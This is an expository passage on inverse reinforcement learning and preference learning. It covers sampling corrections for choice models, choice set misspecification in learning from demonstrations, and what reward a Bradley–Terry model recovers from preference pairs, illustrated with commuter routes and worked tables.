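Economists met the sampling problem decades earlier. A household looking for a home chooses from more dwellings than an analyst can list. McFadden proved in 1978 that the analyst can compare the chosen home with a small sample instead, provided the estimate allows for how the sample arose. Let D be the sampled set, including the chosen option, and let P(D | j) be the probability that the analyst would have drawn D if the person had chosen j. Economists call the reward of an option its utility, V. The corrected choice rule adds ln P(D | j) to the utility of every option in D:

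The probability that option i was chosen, given the comparison set D, is P(i | D) = exp(V_i + ln P(D | i)) / Σ exp(V_j + ln P(D | j)), where the sum runs over every j in D.

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Before the analyst draws D, the probability that the person chose j is proportional to exp(V_j). Multiplying this by P(D | j) and dividing by the sum of these products over the options in D gives the formula. Estimates that use it approach the true values as the number of observed choices grows, even if each sampled set is small. McFadden requires only that the sampling could have produced the same D whichever option in it the person had chosen.

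If the analyst would have been equally likely to draw D whichever of its options was chosen, the correction adds the same number to each utility and cancels. This happens when the analyst pairs the chosen option with one other picked at random, or fixes a list without looking at the choice and discards any choice that isn't on it. The fixed class of good paths in the taxi study can meet this condition, so the shortcut needn't distort the weights if the exponential rule holds for routes.

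Random sampling is inefficient when people are very unlikely to choose most of the options. Dekker, Bansal and Huo (2021) note in *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives* that, with a very large choice set, good estimates may require a prohibitively large random sample. Analysts therefore often favour options that people are likely to choose, such as destinations close to the chosen one. When they do, the correction no longer cancels in general.

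Suppose an analyst studies the 1,000 commuting trips. For each trip, the analyst puts the chosen route in the comparison set and adds each of the other two routes with a fixed probability that is higher for more popular routes.

| Route | Trips | True utility | Probability of adding the route when not chosen | Estimated utility without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 600 | 1.79 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
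| Ring road | 300 | 1.10 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Back road | 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

For some trips, the sampled set is the motorway and the back road. A motorway trip produces this set with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because the analyst has to add the back road and leave out the ring road, so 72 of the 600 motorway trips have it. A back-road trip produces it with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so 48 of the 100 back-road trips have it. In this subset the commuter seems to prefer the motorway by only 72 to 48, although the real odds are six to one. The other sets are distorted in the same way, and without the correction the motorway and the ring road come out exactly equal. The correction divides each count by its probability, which gives 72/0.12 = 600 and 48/0.48 = 100, and the estimate returns to 1.79.

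Oversampling popular options therefore lowers their estimated utilities. The motorway often appears in sets where the commuter chose another route, so it looks like one that people often reject. If the analyst sampled each route in proportion to its popularity, the estimates for all three would be equal, showing no preference. If the sampling favoured popular routes even more, the estimated order would reverse.

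If q_j is the probability of adding option j to D, then under this sampling scheme ln P(D | j) equals −ln q_j plus a term that is the same for every option in D. Guided cost learning makes the same correction when it divides by q(τ), which subtracts ln q(τ) from each trajectory's reward. Leaving out the correction would have the same effect there, too. As the policy improved, it would supply more good trajectories, and the learner would count them as evidence against the behaviour they share with the demonstrations.

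McFadden lets the analyst skip the correction in one case. If the sampling depends only on an option's class, such as its neighbourhood, and each class has its own constant in the model, the constants can absorb the distortion, leaving the other weights unaffected. The constants then reflect both people's preferences and the analyst's sampling. The proof also relies on the exponential rule. Dekker and colleagues show that the same correction is enough for models in which tastes vary between people, when the analyst uses Bayesian methods that estimate each person's tastes individually.

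### Alternatives assumed or labelled to be worse

The methods described so far do not label alternatives as good or bad in advance. A sampled trajectory may be better than the demonstration, and the learner infers the trajectory's reward. Other methods treat the alternatives as bad from the start.

D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum published in 2019, generates its own ranked trajectories, so no person has to compare them. The learner first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then runs it repeatedly, replacing more of its actions with random ones each time. It assumes that more noise means worse behaviour, ranks the trajectories accordingly and fits a reward to pairs of them with the Bradley–Terry model. Because the learner fits a trend from very bad behaviour to fairly good, it can extend that trend and sometimes train a policy that outperforms the demonstrator, which simple copying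 isn't designed to do.

The noise also determines which features the learner can separate. Random turns make the commuter's trip longer, slower and more winding all at once. Comparing clean trips with noisy ones shows that the commuter minds at least one of these changes, but not which one.

In learning from failure, the learner receives demonstrations labelled as failures along with successful ones. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson proposed a version of maximum causal entropy IRL for this in 2016. The learner matches the average features of the successes while moving away from those of the failures. Each feature's weight has one part that comes from matching the successes and another that is proportional to the difference between the learner's own behaviour and the failures on that feature. If the failures have as much of a feature as the successes do, the second part is zero once the learner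 matches the successes. Failed trips that used the motorway as often as the successful ones would therefore add nothing to the motorway's weight.

### Which rewards remain

All these methods pick one reward, or a distribution over rewards, from many that fit. Recent theory describes the whole collection, which it calls the feasible reward set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define it through a policy's occupancy, the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each action in each situation. A reward r is feasible if the demonstrator's occupancy d_E earns at least as much as every other achievable occupancy d:

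r·(d_E − d) ≥ 0 for every d.

Each alternative policy contributes one inequality, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all of them. If the demonstrator may fall short of the best policy by up to ε, each inequality loosens to r·(d_E − d) ≥ −ε. With several demonstrators, the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy the inequalities for every demonstrator.

Imperfect demonstrators can still be informative. Suppose a motorway, a ring road and a back road have rewards that sum to 1. One driver always takes the motorway, and its reward is at most 0.1 below the best route's. The rewards could then be 0.5 for the motorway, 0 for the ring road and 0.5 for the back road. A second driver always takes the ring road, and its reward is at most 0.2 below the best route's. This driver may be worse than the first, but the ring road's reward can no longer be 0, which rules out the rewards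 above. Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of possible rewards. They also show that, with enough coverage, a learner can recover the rewards consistent with an optimal demonstrator without seeing anyone close to optimal.

They construct datasets on which a maximum entropy method and a ranking method of the D-REX type stay wrong by a fixed amount while their own guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight. This proves that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. Their method also needs a correct value of ε for each demonstrator, so someone has to know how far each driver falls short of the best before knowing what "best" means. That may be no easier than choosing a model of human error. A reward function that gives all three routes the same reward also passes every test, however many drivers there are.

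The exponential rule excludes that last solution, since a person with equal rewards would choose at random and the commuter doesn't. But other ambiguities survive even when the learner knows every alternative. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give the exact extent of one of them. Take any function c that assigns a number to each situation s. The reward

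r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ·E[c(s′)],

where s′ is the next situation and E its average over what might happen, produces the same behaviour as r. Every other reward that produces this behaviour has the same form. The shift drops out for the same reason as a shared feature does, because it changes the long-run value of every action in a situation by the same amount.

For example, let γ be 0.9, treat the ring road as a single step, and set c to −5 there and 0 elsewhere. Turning onto the ring road now adds 4.5 to the reward. Leaving it subtracts 5 one step later, which is worth 4.5 at the time of the turn, so the two cancel and the commuter's behaviour stays the same. Suppose roadworks then divert the turn onto the back road. The turn still adds 4.5, but the 5 for leaving the ring road is never subtracted. A planner that uses r′ may therefore take the diversion to gain 4.5 that the commuter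 never cared about.

If the environment doesn't change, the ambiguity doesn't affect comparisons between policies, because it adds the same amount to each policy's total reward. van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities can serve as the reward for such comparisons. This reward doesn't explain why a commuter takes the motorway, since it only restates that the commuter tends to take it, but it gives the right difference in value between any two policies in the same environment.

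Predicting behaviour in a new environment takes more information. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a learner can determine the reward up to a constant by watching the same person in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences. An option with a known reward also helps. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero, which let them separate a reader's enjoyment of the current episode from the hope of better ones. The learner also has to know how patient the person is. Choices alone don't reveal this without further assumptions, so van der Laan and colleagues take the discount factor γ as given.

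If no such information is available, the learner has to pick from the feasible set by some convention. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three kinds. Some use any feasible reward, without ensuring that it carries over to new conditions. Others plan for the worst reward in the set, which can make them too cautious, and others average over the set. The usual average gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, which favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli derive weights that remove this bias, along with a formula for the average reward. Their average is easier to defend than an arbitrary pick, but it can still be wrong about a particular commuter when the roadworks start.

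## What happens when the learner assumes the wrong options

The robot's arithmetic was correct, but it misjudged the peanut shopper because it counted the cheaper packet as rejected when the shopper had never noticed it. Freedman and colleagues call this kind of mismatch choice set misspecification, and they ran simulations to find out which mismatches do the most damage.

### Five kinds of mismatch

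The classification depends on how the robot's assumed choice set differs from the person's real one, and on whether the person could choose the option that would have suited them best. That option is in both sets in the A classes, but only in the robot's set in the B classes. A class is numbered 1 if the robot's set leaves out some of the person's options and adds none, 2 if it adds some and leaves out none, and 3 if it does both.

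There is no class B1, because if the robot adds no options, the best option can't be in its set alone. Freedman and colleagues also exclude cases where the person does something outside the robot's set, since the robot can then detect that its set is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour.

The simulations used four grids of 20 by 20 squares, some with varying amounts of lava. Each run started in the top left corner and ended at a goal in the bottom right corner or after 35 steps. The robot knew how much the goal was worth but not how the person felt about lava or long routes. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid (24 pairs in all) from the routes that would be best under at least one possible reward. A simulated person then demonstrated the best route in their own set.

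The robot updated its beliefs from this demonstration twice, once with the person's real set of options and once with the assumed set. The researchers compared how confident the robot was after each update, and how well it did under the true reward when it acted on the resulting beliefs. Regret is the reward lost by using the assumed set instead of the real one. It can be negative, because a robot that knows the real set is still uncertain after one demonstration, and a wrong set may happen to move its beliefs closer to the true reward.

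| Class | Robot's set | Could the person choose the best option? | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves options out | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options | No | Too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Does both | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to how well the robot did. The mean for B3 is high because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst of which reached 24.7. With only 24 cases per class, the standard error is about 0.13 for B2 and 1.3 for B3, so both means are less than two standard errors above zero. The experiment clearly shows that a B3 error can lead to very high regret, but it gives only a rough estimate of the average.

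The results for A1 and A2 are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. It concerns two choice sets, X and Y, from which the person would demonstrate the same route. If the person has X and the robot assumes Y, regret is the robot's reward from learning with X minus its reward from learning with Y. If the person has Y and the robot assumes X, the demonstration is the same, so the regret has the same size but the opposite sign. When the two situations are equally likely, the regrets cancel and expected regret is zero. The same argument works for confidence. But the cancellation depends on the robot being as likely to leave options out as to add them, so it isn't guaranteed when a designer always errs in one direction.

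### When the inferred goal is the opposite of the real one

In one B3 case, the person disliked both lava and long routes but could demonstrate only two poor routes, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set included that route but not the other, along with routes that were shorter and crossed less lava. The demonstrated route was the longest in the robot's set and had the most lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked both lava and long routes.

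A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each square of lava is worth either −1 or +1 to the person, the learner initially considers both values equally likely, and b is 1. The person can cross either 9 or 10 squares of lava and chooses 9.

| Squares of lava on the routes the learner assumes | What the learner concludes about lava | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 (the real set) | The person dislikes it | 2.7 to 1 |
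| 9, 5, 0 (class B3) | The person likes it | About 8,000 to 1 |
| 10, 9, 5, 0 (class B2) | The person likes it | About 2,200 to 1 |

Adding the 10-square route to the assumed set restores the evidence that the person avoided it, but the two imaginary routes still outweigh that evidence. So class B2 can also produce a confident error, even though it did much less damage than B3 in the grids. The peanut example is also a B2 case. The purchase was the worst item in the robot's set, so the robot inferred every preference backwards.

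Freedman and colleagues built a fifth grid around a mistake that people might make. Many people think of a goal as the place where a route ends, so the simulated person considers only routes that end there. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, and its choice set includes one more route, which avoids the lava but doesn't end at the goal. The person demonstrates a long route to the goal that crosses some lava. The robot assumes the person could have taken the lava-free route and rejected it, so its beliefs end up both too vague and badly wrong, with a regret of 0.666. This is a single case designed to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But the other four grids used random choice sets, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

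Despite this case, they suggest designers err towards assuming a large set, because that makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely.

### The spilled coffee

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) recommend the opposite in *I Know What You Meant*. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints and the person is a beginner, so at best they spill three quarters of the coffee. Most IRL methods assume that the person could have demonstrated any movement the arm can make. Most of those movements spill less than the person did, so the robot infers that the person wanted to spill coffee.

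Jonnavittula and Losey assume that the person always picks their best available option and that no two options have the same reward. Each candidate reward then gives the demonstration a probability of 1 if it is the best option in the assumed set, and 0 if it isn't. Adding options to the set can turn a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1. A robot that overestimates what the person can do will therefore rule out at least as many rewards as it should, and one that underestimates will rule out no more than it should. They conclude that overestimating makes a robot too confident and underestimating makes it too cautious. Strictly, this also requires the candidate rewards to start equally likely, since ruling out a strong favourite can leave the robot less certain than before.

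In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's options assumes one that is better under the true reward than anything the person could do. It then rules out the true reward and can become certain of a false one. The worst case of underestimating is a robot that assumes the person could only have done what they did, so it learns nothing and keeps its original beliefs. Jonnavittula and Losey consider this the safer way to fail.

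The robot could wait for the person to reveal their whole choice set, but people teaching a task seldom demonstrate their worst options. Suppose the person can either tilt the cup or turn it upside down, the two options differ in reward by 1, and b is 5. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that the robot has at most a 29 percent chance of seeing the cup upside down in 50 demonstrations.

Their algorithm generates the alternatives instead. It starts with the person's demonstrations and adds movements that the person could probably have made with no more skill or effort. Some are noisy versions of a demonstration, as if the person's hand had slipped. The algorithm finds others by searching for similar movements that need fewer joystick commands, or whose commands change less from moment to moment. In the coffee example, these alternatives spill more than the person did, so the robot infers that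 the person was trying to keep the cup upright. It can then do so better than the person did.

D-REX also compares demonstrations with noisy alternatives. Jonnavittula and Losey tested a version of it alongside their own method and a standard one that treats every movement as possible. Ten students at Virginia Tech used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks, giving three to five demonstrations of each. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly. In one, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle, but the joystick controlled only the gripper's position. In another, noise disturbed the arm's motion while the student tried to stack a marker. In the third, a coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. Jonnavittula and Losey's method estimated the true reward more accurately than the other two and led to better robot behaviour, and the students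 rated it higher.

The study is small, and it tested students rather than the people with physical disabilities for whom the researchers hope to build such robots. The method treats every demonstration as the limit of someone's ability, so it should do well when that is true. But the study had no task in which people could demonstrate exactly what they wanted, so it doesn't show how often the robot would try to improve on a demonstration that was already right. The algorithm also has settings that may need adjusting for each environment.

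### Which error is safer

These two papers seem to contradict each other about confidence as well as about what to do. Freedman and colleagues find that a set with missing options makes the robot overconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes the robot cautious. The results differ partly because Freedman and colleagues' robot expects people to make mistakes.

In the example with four answers, choosing A from {A, B} raises the probability that the person values only correctness to 0.594. If the learner adds C to the set, the same choice leaves the probability at 0.5. That example contains ties, which Jonnavittula and Losey exclude, but a small change removes them. Suppose the person values one feature at 1 and the other at 0.1, and the learner doesn't know which is which. A person who never makes mistakes would choose A from either set, whichever feature they value more, so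 the probability would stay at 0.5. If the learner allows for mistakes, with b at 1, the probability is 0.582 for {A, B} and 0.5 for {A, B, C}. Without ties, the larger set therefore lowers the learner's confidence only because the learner allows for mistakes.

Allowing for mistakes doesn't always prevent overconfidence. Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated people who chose with varying amounts of noise and had limits, such as being able to steer only one of three cars at a time. The robot that treated every movement as possible was still overconfident.

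Whether people can do what they want matters more for the choice between a large and a small set. Suppose the person picks the best of their real options, and the learner's set has n options, none better than the one picked. The Boltzmann rule then gives the choice a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward. No other reward can give it a probability above 1, so a single choice can shift the odds against the true reward by at most a factor of n. This limit doesn't apply if the learner's set contains a better option than the one picked. In the lava example, which had such an option, a set of three routes shifted the odds by a factor of 8,000.

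All the A classes meet this condition, and so does any set made up only of things the person could have done. This supports Jonnavittula and Losey's preference for small sets when people can't do what they want. A large set is as safe only if the person's best option was actually available. Freedman and colleagues' averages are consistent with this. Adding options produced a regret of −0.04 when the best option was available and 0.228 when it wasn't. But the limit applies to each choice separately, so ten choices from badly chosen pairs could still shift the odds against the truth by a factor of about 1,000.

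Economists have a related result for the logit model, which applies the Boltzmann rule to people's purchases. Wrongly adding options to someone's choice set makes the estimates inconsistent, meaning they stay wrong however much data the analyst collects. McFadden showed that estimates from a subset of the real options can still be consistent. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, recommend building such subsets from what people have bought. A household that bought three brands of chocolate bar over a year must have known about all three. If its choice set didn't change during the year, the analyst can safely assume that all three were options every time. If the household was still discovering brands, the analyst can include only those it had bought up to that point.

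The economists' result is compatible with the overconfidence in class A1 because it assumes that people really do choose according to the Boltzmann rule. Someone who cares only about politeness and chooses that way from {A, B, C} will pick B as often as A. A learner that assumes {A, B} and ignores any choice of C will eventually infer that the person doesn't favour correctness. Freedman and colleagues' simulated person never makes mistakes, although the learner expects some. If such a person cares a little about correctness as well, they pick A every time, and the learner becomes increasingly confident that correctness is what matters.

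A subset of the options can also mislead the learner if the data still include choices of the missing options under another label. Surveys often describe hypothetical products and let people say they would buy none of them. Someone who answers "none" may prefer a real product that the analyst hasn't listed. Recording that choice as a refusal makes the hypothetical products look less valuable than they are. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* compares models with and without such real alternatives, and its results suggest that ignoring them can noticeably bias estimates of how much people would benefit from a product.

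### When a missing option looks like a dislike

Car insurance choices provide evidence that people often consider only some of the available options. A deductible is the part of a claim that the customer pays. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) examines 111,890 American households that could choose a deductible of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. The company's prices made $200 a poor choice for almost everyone. Going from $100 to $200 lowered the premium by the same amount as going from $200 to $250, but it added $100 to the customer's share of a claim instead of $50. A household that found the first increase worthwhile should have accepted the second as well. Yet 15.2 percent chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined.

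A learner that assumes every household considered all five options can't explain this pattern as ordinary noise, because under the Boltzmann rule an option that is always worse than one of two others can't be more popular than those two combined. The pattern is easy to explain if many households never considered $100 or $250, perhaps because a sales agent didn't quote those options. Barseghyan and colleagues estimate that at least 76 percent of households must have chosen from a limited set. That figure depends on their model of how people weigh risks, including the assumption that each household picks the best option it considers.

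The assumed set also affects how the learner judges people's attitude to risk. Earlier studies that assumed people considered every option often found implausibly strong risk aversion. When Barseghyan and colleagues assumed only that each household considered at least three options, the data were consistent with a much wider range of risk aversion. To avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000, the average household might pay anywhere from $62 to $307 more than the expected loss. So the households may be much less cautious than earlier studies suggested, though the data don't prove it.

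Purchases alone often can't show whether somebody dislikes an option or has overlooked it. If a new fuel-efficient car sells badly, buyers may not care about fuel economy, or they may not have heard of the car. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) proves that if the options each person considers stay the same when prices change, there is always a model that predicts the same purchases, at the prices and incomes under study, in which everyone considers every option and gives the overlooked ones a low utility.

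Bhattacharya and Martin show that both models give the same estimate of how much money would compensate people for a price rise. The choice of model does matter for a robot that shops for the peanut buyer. The robot can see both packets, and it will pass over the cheaper one because it has inferred that the shopper dislikes it. If the shopper had only overlooked that packet, they might be glad to have it. A very large discount could help show whether people dislike a product or haven't considered it. If nearly everyone who considers the product would take it at that price, those who still don't probably haven't considered it.

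The same confusion arises in travel data, where many things besides taste limit what people can do. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, list six possible reasons why a traveller seems to avoid a toll road:

- the traveller doesn't want to pay;
- the traveller has to drop a child at school by a certain time;
- the traveller has no access to a vehicle;
- the traveller lacks information;
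- there is a gap in the GPS record;
- other people's driving has caused congestion.

A flexible enough reward function can fit the detour whichever of these is true. Likewise, someone who seems to prefer staying at home may be looking after children or have no transport they can use. A city that used the inferred preference to plan its bus routes might decide that this person doesn't need a bus.

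Tran and colleagues recommend modelling what people can do separately from what they value. For example, a one-way street should be part of the map, rather than appear as a strong dislike of driving in one direction. It is hard to learn both the constraints and the reward from trips alone, so the learner needs other information, such as traffic rules, travellers' reports of the options they had, or the same person's behaviour in several tasks.

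### When the menu depends on the chooser's tastes

A learner can know exactly which options each person had and still infer the wrong preferences when people with different tastes are offered different options. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) calls this problem choice set confounding.

In one example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a cat over a dog three times out of four. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog over a cat equally often. Nobody chooses a fish. Cat people usually see a menu of cat and dog, while dog people usually see a menu that also includes a fish.

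| Menu | Share choosing a dog in the data | Share if everyone saw this menu |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 50% | 62.5% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 70% | 62.5% |

The fish seems to make dogs more attractive only because more dog people see the second menu. The attraction effect produces the same pattern by changing people's choices. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that a mixed population can produce any pattern of choice probabilities if the menus people see depend on their tastes, even when every person follows the Boltzmann rule. So without information about the choosers, a learner can't tell from the choices whether an added option influenced anyone.

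In a survey of how San Francisco residents travel to work, 72 percent of people drove alone if their recorded options were driving alone, sharing a car and public transport. Among those who could also cycle, 83 percent drove alone. It would be strange if having a bicycle made people more likely to drive. Tomlinson and colleagues think the result arose because people with different recorded options also differed in other ways. Researchers had worked out the options from survey answers, counting driving as an option, for example, if the person had a licence and the household had a car. When Tomlinson and colleagues included personal details in their models, letting the options influence one another no longer improved the fit significantly.

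They also analysed hotel bookings on Expedia, where the site decides which hotels a customer sees. If it shows people hotels that already suit them, many will pick the cheapest, and a learner will conclude that they care about price more than they do. To correct for this, the researchers gave each booking a weight inversely proportional to the estimated probability that the site would show that set of hotels to that customer. With these weights, the estimated dislike of high prices fell sharply.

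This correction works only if the learner knows everything about the customer that influenced the menu. Tomlinson and colleagues had details such as the number of adults and children in the party, but they had no bookings from random menus to check the result against. They could make that check in simulated data, where tying menus more closely to tastes made standard models better at predicting new choices from the same kind of menu and worse at predicting choices from random ones. A developer who tests a model only on more data from the same source would therefore see its accuracy rise as its estimates of people's preferences got worse.

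## What reward a collection of preference pairs defines

With preference pairs, the learner doesn't have to guess which options a person had, but someone still has to choose which two responses to pair, and in some datasets a procedure also decides which one counts as rejected. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the pairs themselves and work out what reward these decisions produce, without assuming that anyone chose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

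### From pairs to preference probabilities

Write P(x, y, y′) for the share of a dataset's pairs that have prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. The same two responses can also appear the other way round. The conditional preference distribution is the share of their pairs in which y is the chosen one:

ω(y over y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)].

If y is the chosen response in 30 pairs and y′ in 10, ω is 0.75.

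Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of y over y′ are exp(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). A reward can therefore reproduce ω exactly if, and only if, each response has a positive number h(x, y) such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The reward is then log h. As in Luce's rule, the odds must multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, a Bradley–Terry reward can fit all three pairs only if A beats C by 6 to 1.

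### When the two responses come from separate sources

Some ways of building a dataset guarantee that the condition holds. Suppose a developer draws chosen responses from one source, with probabilities p₊(y | x), and rejected responses from another, with probabilities p₋(y | x), and draws the two independently for each prompt. The share of pairs with y chosen over y′ is then proportional to p₊(y)·p₋(y′), and the share with y′ chosen over y is proportional to p₊(y′)·p₋(y). Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of the required form, so

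r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)],

up to a constant for each prompt. A response gets a high reward if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Relative entropy IRL scored the commuter's routes with the same formula, with the baseline policy in place of the rejected responses.

Take three responses to one prompt, and keep the chosen responses the same while changing the negatives.

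| Response | Share of chosen responses | Reward if negatives are one third each | Reward if negatives are 60%, 20%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| Second | 40% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Third | 10% | −1.20 | −0.69 |

The first response is best with uniform negatives, but the second is best with the other negatives, even though the chosen responses are the same. In the dataset with the other negatives, the first response is chosen over the second with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the second over the first with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so a reward model fit to that dataset must score the second higher.

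Whether the new ranking is useful depends on where the negatives come from, as with the commuter's baseline. The ranking doesn't measure quality, because nobody compared the first response with the second.

*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) uses the same ratio to fit a statistical model, by training a classifier to separate real data from artificial noise. As *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) explains, the user specifies the noise distribution, and the classifier's score is the logarithm of the model's density minus the logarithm of the noise density, apart from an adjustment for the amount of noise. Because the noise density is known, the user can add its logarithm back to recover the model's density. Similarly, adding log p₋ to either reward column above removes the effect of the negatives and gives the logarithms of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

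The usual Bradley–Terry loss has no such correction. In noise-contrastive estimation, the choice of noise affects how well the method works, and *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) shows that the best noise generally differs from the data distribution. In preference learning without the correction, the choice of negatives can also change which reward is the right answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) shows that DPO is equivalent to a ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation that uses a single noise sample as the rejected response.

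### When judges label the pairs

The negatives have this effect in the example because the procedure decides which response counts as chosen. The developer could instead pick only which two responses to show and let judges choose between them. If the developer shows y and y′ with probability s, and the judges choose y with probability ω, then y is preferred to y′ in a share s·ω of the comparisons, and y′ to y in a share s·(1 − ω). The factor s cancels from the conditional preference distribution, leaving the judges' probabilities. McFadden's correction for sampled alternatives also cancels when the sampling doesn't depend on the choice.

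Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted reward reproduces the judges' probabilities for every pair in the dataset if some reward available to the learner can. Suppose the judges' rewards for three responses are 0.41, 0.18 and −1.20. The judges choose the first over the second about five times in nine. Showing them that pair ten times as often gives each response ten times as many wins, so the estimated gap stays at 0.22.

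Showing the pair more often makes the estimated gap more precise. Its standard error is about 0.20 after 100 comparisons, nearly as large as the gap, and 0.02 after 10,000.

The pairs also have to connect all the responses. If the judges only compare the first response with the second, the data contain no information about the third. The judges don't need to see every pair, though. If they compare both the first and the second with the third, the learner can get the gap between the first two by subtraction. A neural reward model will still score a response that no chain of comparisons reaches, but that score depends on how the model generalises from other responses.

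With judged pairs, the log-ratio formula can't simply use the overall frequencies of chosen and rejected responses. It requires the two to be independent, but judging usually makes them dependent, because a poor response is rarely chosen unless the other one is poor too. If the judges see each of the three pairs equally often, the overall frequencies put the first response 0.32 above the second, when the true gap is 0.22.

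Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence, such as when someone creates the chosen response by editing the rejected one, as a warning that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit. This can be a false alarm, because independence guarantees that a Bradley–Terry reward exists, but one can also exist without independence, as it does for these judges. Checking whether odds multiply across three responses is a more direct test, but it needs repeated comparisons of the same responses, and many datasets use each response only once.

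### When no single reward fits

Pukdee and colleagues also show what training does when no reward fits exactly. They rewrite the Bradley–Terry loss as

loss = constant + Z · E[ KL( ω(y over y′ | x) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) ) ].

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a reward gap into a probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probability is from the one in the data. Z is a fixed positive number. E averages over pairs of responses, weighting each pair by how often the dataset compares it. If some reward fits every pair exactly, it makes every divergence zero, and the frequencies don't matter. Otherwise, a better fit to one pair means a worse fit to another, and the more frequent pair has more influence on the fitted reward.

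Disagreement between people alone can cause this, even if each person is consistent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each majority is then two thirds of the annotators. The table gives the rewards that minimise the loss when one pair makes up 80 percent of the data and the other two make up 10 percent each.

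| Most frequent pair | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| C and A | −0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| None (equal shares) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotators are the same in every row, yet any of the three responses can rank highest. More data in the same proportions would only reduce the uncertainty in the learner's estimate.

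When the developer draws both responses from the same distribution, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that this holds with unlimited data and a separate reward for each response. This follows because, at the minimum of the loss, changing any one response's reward can't reduce the loss, so each response's average win rate under the model must equal its average win rate in the data. A higher reward always means a higher win rate under the model, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate in the data.

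The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives are in the pool. Suppose people compare descriptions of Paris, and 55 percent of them prefer romance, then art, then food. The other 45 percent prefer art, then food, then romance. With one description of each kind, romance wins 55 percent of its comparisons on average, and art wins 72.5 percent because everybody prefers it to food. If the pool gains nine near-copies of the art description, and the ten art descriptions each win half their comparisons with one another, romance still averages 55 percent, but each art description falls to 54 percent, so romance moves into first place.

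Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, demonstrated a similar reversal with generated text. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave romance the highest average reward. After they added near-duplicates, art had the highest. They then weighted each description by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other description in the data. A cluster of near-copies shares roughly the weight that one description would have had, and with this weighting, adding the near-duplicates hardly changed the average rewards.

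Procaccia and colleagues constructed this example to show the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how common it is. Their remedy also depends on a measure of how similar two answers are. If that measure scores a correct answer and a subtly wrong one as nearly identical, the weighting will treat them as duplicates.

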